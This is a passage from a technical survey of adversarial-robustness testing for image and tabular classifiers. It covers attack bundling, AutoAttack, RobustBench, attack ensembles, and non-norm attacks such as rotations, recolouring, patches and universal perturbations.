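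| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD | ℓ∞ budget that fits inside it | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70.1% | 4/255 | 49.3% |
| 2.0 | 69.1% | 8/255 | 15.8% |
| 3.5 | 65.5% | 16/255 | 4.2% |

If both tests used the same trained network, its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.2%, not 65.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to the sign step in ℓ∞ PGD, which discards the gradient's magnitudes. That may explain why the ℓ∞ attack worked better, but the examples it found are still within the ℓ2 budget.

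The ℓ2 attack was weak on the ordinary network too, leaving 14.3% accuracy at a budget of 3.5, compared with 0.3% for ℓ∞ PGD at 16/255. Part of the problem may be that the researchers used CleverHans, one of the libraries whose PGD returned the last image instead of the best one. On the network trained by reinforcement learning, successive gradients often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the attack may have reached adversarial examples and then moved away from them. Checking for a wrongly returned image would show whether this happened.

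The researchers acknowledge that reinforcement learning doesn't remove adversarial examples and recommend combining it with adversarial training. The evidence for the combination is better. On CIFAR-10, it kept 36.3% accuracy under APGD and 32.4% after the Square Attack, compared with 24.9% and 19.6% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it kept 18.0% under APGD, slightly less than the 19.0% for adversarial training alone.

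Even the combined method was less accurate on CIFAR-10 against examples made on the ordinary adversarially trained network (22.6%) than against direct ℓ2 PGD (48.6%), a warning sign that the direct attack had failed. A more convincing test would run SPSA on the combined network, along with a version of PGD that averages gradients over small random changes to the image.

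## Combining attacks to test a model

A tester who runs PGD, SPSA and a transfer attack on one network must draw one conclusion from three accuracy figures. Reporting all three, or only the lowest, can make the network look more robust than it is.

### Combining results image by image

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and three attacks with the same norm and budget break some of them:

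| Attack | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50% |
| C | 8 | 90% |
| A, B and C combined | 1 to 8 | 20% |

An attacker with the weights can try all three attacks on each image and submit whichever version works, so the model classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly. The lowest figure for a single attack, 50%, describes an attacker who must use the same attack on every image. C fools the model on an image that A and B both miss, even though it looks almost useless by itself.

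Readers can't work out the combined accuracy from the separate results. The three attacks broke four, five and one images, so the combined accuracy could have been anywhere from 50%, if the attacks overlapped as much as possible, to 0%, if no two attacks broke the same image.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls combining attacks "attack bundling" and shows that the lowest accuracy under any single attack can overstate a model's robustness. If 100 attacks each fool the model on a different one of 100 images, accuracy is 99% under each attack but 0% under the combination. Running one attack with several restarts is a common form of bundling.

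Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several versions before committing to one. Goodfellow notes that a service may ban an account that appears to do this, and that an attacker who sees the image only at the last moment may not have time to. If the model is randomized, a version that worked once may fail the next time, so the attacker should pick the one that works best on average over several tries.

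### The four members of AutoAttack

The best-known combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with APGD in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They wanted a test that needs no tuning, because badly chosen settings had led to many false claims of robustness.

| Member | Gradient use | Steps per image | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
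| APGD with cross-entropy | gradient-based | 100 | fixed-budget |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | gradient-based | 100 for each of 9 target classes | fixed-budget |
| Targeted FAB | gradient-based | 100 for each of 9 target classes | minimum-norm |
| Square Attack | gradient-free, score-based | up to 5,000 queries | fixed-budget |

All four attacks are iterative and run in whichever norm the test uses, originally ℓ∞ or ℓ2. They differ only in gradient use, since the Square Attack is the only one that doesn't use gradients.

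Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy because it is widely used and did best against randomised defences. They added the DLR loss to avoid vanishing gradients like those of distilled networks. Vanishing gradients made PGD with cross-entropy ineffective on one CIFAR-10 network until they divided the logits by a constant.

Targeted APGD aims at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, with a modified DLR loss for each target $t$:

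$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

With the original denominator, $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$, the loss would equal 1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target ranked third, whatever the logits were, so it would have no useful gradient. Targeted APGD beat the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

FAB adds variety because it searches for the nearest misclassified input, and it had worked on some models with masked gradients. Untargeted FAB needs a gradient for every class at each step, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the true class and one target class. The Square Attack is included because it needs no gradients.

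Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defences. AutoAttack left lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. These are some of the ℓ∞ results:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network 1 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
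| CIFAR-10, network 2 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, network 3 | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

Three of the four attacks in the combination each fail badly on at least one network. APGD with cross-entropy has almost no effect on network 1, the Square Attack is about 71 points behind the best attack on network 2, and FAB breaks no images on k-winners-take-all. Targeted APGD is the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best. On network 3, the combination beats the best single attack by 2.2 points because the attacks break different images.

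For randomised defences, AutoAttack averages each gradient over 20 random draws. It leaves out FAB because FAB's examples lie so close to the decision boundary that the model is likely to classify them correctly on a new draw.

### How RobustBench uses AutoAttack

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with more than 120 evaluations by 2021. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) sets the perturbation budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. This saves time and gives the same combined result as running every attack on every image.

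The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence, which correspond to the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, because adapted attacks such as BPDA are hard to standardise.
- Models with a random component, because the same image can get different labels on different runs, which changes even the definition of robust accuracy.
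- Models that run an optimisation before classifying the image, because attacks on them usually need losses designed by hand.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences usually make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. A designer who runs AutoAttack on an excluded kind of defence should be suspicious of the result, even though the code will still produce a number.

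Masking can also occur in models that satisfy the rules, such as k-winners-take-all. The Square Attack lowered that model's accuracy by more than ten points after AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks had finished. Running the Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one then cut the accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points. RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks, including ones adapted to the defence, and lists the lowest known accuracy in a separate column.

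### Which members matter

Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?* (2025), measured what each member adds. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against three adversarially trained models and one that relies on obfuscated gradients. These are the accuracies after each stage, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and random starts:

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet | PreActResNet | Vision transformer | Obfuscated gradients | Passes per image, WideResNet |
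|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 34.4% | 196 |
| + targeted APGD | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 23.3% | 1,440 |
| + targeted FAB | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.0% | 23.3% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.0% | 13.7% | 6,683 |

FAB and the Square Attack barely reduced accuracy further on the three ordinary models, but more than quadrupled the number of passes. The Square Attack lowered the fourth model's accuracy by almost ten points. The ℓ2 results for the ordinary models showed the same pattern, and random starts and gradient averaging made little difference.

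The order of the attacks affects how useful each one looks. FAB is credited only with images that both versions of APGD missed, so it may be a strong attack that happens to break the same images. Four models are also too few to justify dropping FAB everywhere.

Dropping the Square Attack would be riskier, because a tester may not know in advance whether a model masks its gradients. Running it first on a sample of the images that survived APGD takes less compute than a full run. On the model with obfuscated gradients, the Square Attack broke about 41% of these images, so a random sample of 20 would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Detecting an effect as small as RobustBench's 0.2 points still requires a full run.

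### Choosing attacks under a limit on passes

AutoAttack always runs the same set of attacks and tests one perturbation budget at a time. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues instead combine minimum-norm attacks and let the tester choose how much computation to use. For each image, they keep the smallest adversarial perturbation that any of the attacks found.

They used 30 defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, and chose their attacks using 17 of them:

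1. Run every attack in a pool of seven, which includes FMN, PDPGD, DDN, σ-zero and their minimum-norm version of APGD. Allow each run up to 1,000 passes and record the distances along the way. Add targeted runs and, where the attack supports them, restarts.
2. Start with an empty ensemble. For each possible addition, calculate how much it would raise the average optimality score, the measure from AttackBench, per extra pass.
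3. Make the best addition, recalculate and repeat until the limit on passes is reached or nothing helps.

Suppose one attack would raise the score by 4 points for 400 passes, and another by 3 points for 200. The procedure adds the second attack before the first because it raises the score more per pass. The first may then add much less than 4 points if the two find similar perturbations. This is probably why none of the ℓ2 ensembles includes DDN, although it tied for first place under ℓ2 in AttackBench. The procedure is greedy, so it may miss a better combination.

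An earlier method, in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), also built ensembles automatically, but for one fixed ε.

Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 defences they had held back. The table shows on how many of these the ensemble did at least as well:

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 passes | Whole curve, 12,000 passes | Usual ε only, 12,000 passes |
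|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest under ℓ2, where the larger ensemble left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average at the usual ε. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average, so it is still a good choice for the standard ℓ∞ test. The number of passes it needs varies with the model because it stops attacking an image once one attack succeeds. On the held-out models under ℓ2, it used between 372 and 7,006 passes per image for a single ε.

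The comparison of whole curves may slightly favour the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below the line between two budgets, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Four of the ten ℓ∞ leads at 12,000 passes are under a quarter of a point on the optimality score, small enough for this error to matter.

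All the attacks in the pool use gradients and need access to the model's weights. The ensembles therefore include nothing like the Square Attack, and could badly overstate the robustness of a model with masked gradients. They also don't test the model against transfer or label-only attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say black-box attacks could be added to the pool, since the method needs only a distance for each image.

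### What the curve adds

The ranking of defences can depend heavily on ε. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at different ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten defences moved at least two places. Some movement is inevitable because the ranking at ε = 0 is the ranking by ordinary accuracy.

Even so, some changes are large enough to affect the choice of model. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ examples kept 71.1% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for one trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ examples together. The second network becomes more robust than the first at larger budgets.

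To rank models without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area for an ideal model. The ideal model resists each image for as long as the best real model does. Suppose two models have these distances:

| Image | Model P | Model Q | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 5.33 |

The area is again the average distance, so P scores 4/5.33 = 75% and Q scores 94%. But at ε = 1.5, P still classifies all three images correctly, while Q classifies only two correctly. P is the better choice for an owner who expects small perturbations, despite its lower score, so the curve is more useful than the score alone.

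The curve also gives some information about the most vulnerable images, though only those in the test. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that a figure such as 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. The left end of the curve shows how many images fail at much smaller budgets.

To save computation, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence without a full test if, after 4,000 passes, its curve is already below an established defence's at every ε. More passes can only lower the new defence's curve. However, the established defence's curve is also an estimate, and a better attack might lower it enough to change the ranking.

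### A procedure for testing a new defence

1. State the claim precisely: what the attacker gets from the model, which errors count, the norm, the budget and the pixel scale. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The owner may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract with queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed vector added to the outputs doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.
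2. Choose the test images at random and use the same ones for every attack and model. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about three points either way.
3. Choose general attacks that differ in their losses and in their use of gradients. AutoAttack is a reasonable start under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and it now has an ℓ1 version. Under ℓ0, start with σ-zero and add a gradient-free attack. Include minimum-norm attacks if you want a curve.
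4. Set a limit on passes per image before seeing any results. Run cheap attacks first and drop the images they break, unless you need the smallest distance for each image.
5. Try the attacks on about 100 images and look for the warning signs of masking. If the defence rounds, randomises or optimises its input, repair the gradient first.
6. Design at least one attack for this particular defence. The default settings of existing attacks come from tests on older defences and may not suit a new one.
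7. Run everything on all the images and combine the results image by image. Count every perturbation within the stated budget, whichever norm the attack used, and no others.
8. Report the combined accuracy at the stated ε, with the curve beside it. Put the figures for single attacks in a separate table, where they can help readers spot masking.

### Reading someone else's results table

- If the table gives only separate figures, treat the lowest as an upper limit on robust accuracy.
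- Check that every row uses the same norm, budget, pixel scale and images.
- Find out whether the percentages include images the model got wrong before the attack. A model that classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and 40 after the attack, has a robust accuracy of 40%, but some papers would report 50%.
- Look for a gradient-free attack and results at large budgets, since without them the table can't show the main warning signs of masking.
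- Look for a description of an attack designed for the defence, including which part it targets.
- Check the library, its version and the number of passes.
- Compare the defence with ordinary adversarial training under the same attacks. A gain of one or two points on a few hundred images may be chance.

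## Attacks that the three labels do not describe

The attacks in AutoAttack and similar test suites all limit or minimise an ℓp norm. An attacker who tilts a photograph, puts a sticker in the scene or edits a row in a database may not need to keep any norm small. The gradient and step labels also describe some attacks poorly.

### Rotations and shifts

If a white square of 16 × 16 pixels on a black image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph moves one pixel to the right, one column of 16 pixels turns black and another turns white, so 96 colour values change by their full range. A person would hardly notice the move, but the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 1, an ℓ2 size of 9.8 and an ℓ1 size of 96, which are about 32, 20 and 8 times the usual budgets.

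Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They searched for the worst combination in three ways: 200 steps of PGD on the angle and the two shifts, ten random guesses, and a grid of 775 combinations (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical ones). These are the accuracies that remained:

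| Network | No attack | PGD | Ten guesses | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ examples | 80.2% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Ten guesses beat 200 gradient steps on every network. Three of these networks have no defence, so the result doesn't point to gradient masking as it would under an ℓp budget. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and PGD gets stuck on them. A grid search works because there are only three numbers to choose. A grid with two values for each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image would have more than 10⁹⁰⁰ points.

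Rotating an image also cuts off its corners, which might explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test on images with a black border, so that no part of the original image was lost. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

The grid search is gradient-free, but it is neither one-step nor iterative, because it tries many combinations and no trial builds on an earlier one. A useful label would give the range of angles and shifts and the number of combinations tried.

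### Colour shifts

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, changed an image's colours with a single function, so that all pixels of one colour change in the same way. Their attack, ReColorAdv, sets the function's values on a grid of colours and interpolates between them. It uses gradients to adjust these values, with a penalty for changing similar colours differently.

In one version, each of a pixel's three colour values could change by up to 0.1, about three times the usual ℓ∞ budget. The label "ℓ∞, ε = 0.1" would cover this attack, but also independent noise of the same size on every pixel, which is much easier to see. Another version measured colour differences roughly as people perceive them. It was stronger, reducing an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%, compared with 5.9% for the first version.

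Combining a colour change with ordinary perturbations lets an attacker produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose an attacker may darken a whole greyscale image by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03. Darkening by 10% changes pixels of 0.50 and 0.80 to 0.45 and 0.72, and the attacker can then raise the first to 0.48. The second pixel has changed by 0.08 in total, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, and no single darkening factor produces both final values.

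Laidlaw and Feizi also ran an attack that moves pixels smoothly across the image. These are the accuracies of three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Colour | Moving pixels | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| On ℓ∞ examples | 84.8% | 30.6% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.4% | 53.6% | 59.2% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

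### Patches and physical objects

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed sticker that makes a classifier label images "toaster". When they placed it on a table, the classifier gave the photograph that label with 99% confidence. The sticker doesn't depend on the scene, so the attacker needn't know the lighting, the camera angle or what else is in view.

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) contrasts the patch with traditional attacks, which must keep the perturbation's norm below ε. The norm that fits a patch most closely is ℓ0, since a patch of 50 × 50 pixels changes at most 5% of a 224 × 224 image. But an ℓ0 attacker can change pixels anywhere and choose different ones for each image, whereas a patch is a single block that has to work in many scenes.

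*Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) notes that rotations and patches can have extremely large norms "and yet be indistinguishable when viewed by a human". That may be true of slight rotations, but a patch is visible, even though it leaves the rest of the scene recognisable.

A physical adversarial object has to fool the classifier from many angles. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) designed colour patterns for a 3D-printed turtle and baseball using expectation over transformation. This method averages gradients over random draws, and was later used to defeat randomised defences. Here, each draw was a rendering of the object, with varying angle, distance, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. They optimised the patterns to make the classifier predict the target class, with a penalty on visible changes.

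Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs of each printed object from a variety of viewpoints:

| Object | Target class | Classified as target | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier always recognised the unaltered prints. In simulation, attacks on 200 combinations of object and target class succeeded from 83.4% of viewpoints on average, though some succeeded much less often.

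The norm label is ambiguous here because the attacker changes the pattern once, but the perturbation in the image differs between photographs. Athalye and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance between renderings in a colour space close to human perception and averaged it over viewpoints. That distance isn't comparable with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on pixel values. They also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, so a success rate means little unless it is reported with that range.

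### Attacks prepared in advance

FGSM and BIM start again for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, instead computed one perturbation to add to every image:

1. Start with a perturbation $v = 0$.
2. Take a training image $x$. If adding $v$ already changes the prediction, go to the next image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes $x + v$ across the boundary, and add it to $v$.
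4. Project $v$ back into the budget and continue with the next image. Go through the set repeatedly until $v$ fools enough of the images.

The perturbations, computed from 10,000 training images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, changed the predictions of six ImageNet networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images. These figures include images that the network already got wrong. A perturbation computed from only 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of images. The perturbation built for VGG-19 also fooled the other five networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images.

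A universal perturbation has a clear norm and comes from a gradient-based, iterative search. Applying it to an image takes only one addition, with no gradients or queries. It suits an attacker who has no time to compute anything when the image arrives. It is a weak choice for a tester who wants the worst case for each image, since an attack designed for one image has more freedom within the same norm limit.

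*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which trains a neural network, the generator, to produce a new perturbation for each image. The generator learns to fool the target model or a surrogate. It is also trained against a network that tries to tell altered images from real ones, which pushes it towards realistic images.

Once trained, the generator needs a single forward pass per image. Xiao and colleagues report these times for 1,000 adversarial examples:

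| Attack | Time |
|---|---|
| AdvGAN | less than 0.01 seconds |
| FGSM | 0.06 seconds |
| Attack that optimises each image separately | more than 3 hours |

The times exclude the generator's training. If training took an hour, AdvGAN would have to attack about 72 million images before it saved time over FGSM, but only about 330 to save time over the slow attack. The label "one-step" correctly describes the last stage but omits the training, which takes most of the computing time.

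AdvGAN is much stronger than the label "one-step" suggests. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST network to 88.9%, about the same as their strongest PGD run (89.3%). AdvGAN is gradient-based because its training backpropagates through the target or a surrogate. Xiao and colleagues call the version trained on the target "semi-whitebox", since the attacker needs the target's weights during training but not afterwards.

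### Tables, signals and text

Suppose a loan application lists a mortgage of €100,000, credit-card debt of €10,000 and total debt of €110,000. An attack that lowers only the total by €1,000 changes one number by less than 1%, but the total no longer equals the sum of the two debts. An applicant who pays off €5,000 of card debt changes two numbers by more, but the resulting row is possible. Other entries, such as a date of birth, can't change at all.

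Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that introduced 61 attacks on tabular models, and recorded which of these problems each study dealt with:

| What the study took into account | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Whether the altered row is possible, in any respect | 44 |
| Valid types and ranges | 38 |
| Features that can't change | 33 |
| Links between features | 28 |
| Ranges, fixed features and links together | 13 |
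| Whether the row keeps its meaning | 6 |

Even so, 34 of the studies used an ℓp norm in the attack's objective, probably because many tabular attacks are adapted from image attacks. A perturbation with a small norm can also change a row's meaning. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application has an ℓ0 size of 1, but it may make refusing the loan the right decision.

There is some disagreement about whether an attack must preserve the input's meaning. One of the reviewed papers argues that the threat is real whenever an attacker gets what they want with a row of data that could actually occur, even if the correct answer has changed. That is a sensible way to judge fraud, but it makes robust accuracy hard to define because the tester no longer knows which outputs are errors.

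Some attacks enforce the rules directly, for example by repairing the row after each gradient step. This works only if the list of rules is complete. Others rely on a generator to learn the rules from data, but Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of generated rows broke the rules. Two PGD runs on the same table can therefore have the same three labels even though only one produces rows that could exist.

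Measured signals raise a similar problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies a classifier that normalises and pads each stretch of signal before passing it to a neural network. An attack on the processed numbers can stay within an ℓ∞ budget and still produce a sequence that no allowed change to the original signal could cause. For instance, if padding always adds zeros, no change to the original signal can turn those zeros into 0.01.

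Text consists of separate characters and words, which cannot be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers therefore limit the number of edits, or require the altered text to keep its meaning, instead of limiting an ℓp distance.

### Whether real attackers keep to small norms

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that few do. They looked for realistic attackers under five sets of rules:

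| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | no convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | a pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks unsuspicious | a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content or function | spam, malware |
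| Anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping or an added border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small. Malware authors can rewrite their programs in any way that keeps the programs working. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it than make the subtle changes that are often used as a motivating example, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

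The ℓp budget also describes the first row poorly. Two images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look very different from each other, and shifting an image by one pixel is a large change in every norm.

Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which then had the best defence under the usual ℓ∞ rules. They changed the background freely but left alone each digit and the pixels within a distance of 2 from it. Accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a random line across the image also worked well and took a median of six queries to find an error.

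Their paper also contains the main reply. Goodfellow, a co-author, had introduced ℓp perturbations with Shlens and Szegedy as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If a change is small enough, the correct class stays the same, so a tester can check millions of altered images without anyone labelling them. A model that fails has a fault, regardless of who might exploit it. Goodfellow adds that work on small perturbations can be useful basic research, even if its value for security comes later.

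Researchers hoped that solutions to the toy problem would also work against other kinds of change, but the evidence is mixed. In Laidlaw and Feizi's tests, training on ℓ∞ examples raised accuracy under colour shifts from 3.0% to 50.6%. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, such training raised accuracy under rotations and shifts only from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that these solutions "seem not to generalize", but a tester can't assume that they will work against other kinds of change.

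Training for ℓp robustness also usually increases errors on ordinary images, so an attacker who submits unaltered images until the model misclassifies one will find the defended model easier to fool. Goodfellow suggests weighting errors on ordinary and attacked images by how often the model will face an attacker. In Laidlaw and Feizi's results, the network trained on ℓ∞ examples loses 7.4 points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains 30.6 under the ℓ∞ attack. It makes fewer errors overall only if attacks make up more than about 19% of its inputs. The threshold would be lower if errors under attack did more harm than ordinary ones.

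An ℓp test is a reasonable minimum requirement for an image classifier and a fair way to compare defences. Passing one does not show that a spam filter or a car is secure, because their security depends on what their attackers can do. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that ℓp norms are increasingly controversial, but use them because published attacks have converged on them.

### Attempts to widen the scheme

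Laidlaw and Feizi divide attacks by the kind of change they make. "Additive" attacks change each value separately, and include every ℓp attack. "Functional" attacks apply one function to all the values, and "spatial" attacks move values around. The functional category extends beyond images, and could include replacing a word with a synonym throughout a document or changing the accent in a recording.

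The norm also leaves out the attacker's costs. Sheatsley and colleagues add computing time to the budget:

$$B = \|\delta\|_p + \theta\,T$$

Here $T$ is the time needed to produce the example and θ is the weight that the attacker gives to time. Suppose one attack needs a perturbation of 0.20 and a time of 0.01, and another needs 0.12 and 0.10. With θ = 0, the usual case, the second attack is better. The first is slightly better with θ = 1, where the totals are 0.21 and 0.22, and better by a wider margin with θ = 2, where they are 0.22 and 0.32.

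Sheatsley and colleagues tried values of θ from 0 to 2 and found that some attacks became impractical. But θ has no natural value. Measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds multiplies $T$ by 1,000, so values of θ from different studies can be compared only if the studies scale time and distance in the same way.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which concerns attacks on language models, avoids this weighting by plotting the attacker's success against the average computation per prompt. The plot shows how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. The same kind of plot would work for image classifiers at a fixed ε.

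For attacks prepared in advance, one total is still not enough, because the cost per image depends on how many images the attacker has. Replacing the step label with two entries, for work done once and work done for each input, would solve this. Replacing the norm with a description of what limits the change would cover the other cases:

| Attack | What limits the change | Work done once | Work for each input |
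|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ budget | none | one forward and one backward pass |
| Grid of rotations and shifts | range of angles and shifts | none | up to 775 queries |
| ReColorAdv | one smooth colour function with limited shifts | none | 300 gradient steps |
| Universal perturbation | ℓp budget | repeated passes over a set of images | one addition |
| AdvGAN | ℓ∞ budget | training the generator | one forward pass through the generator |
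| Printed turtle | penalty on visible change, averaged over viewpoints | designing and printing the object | none |
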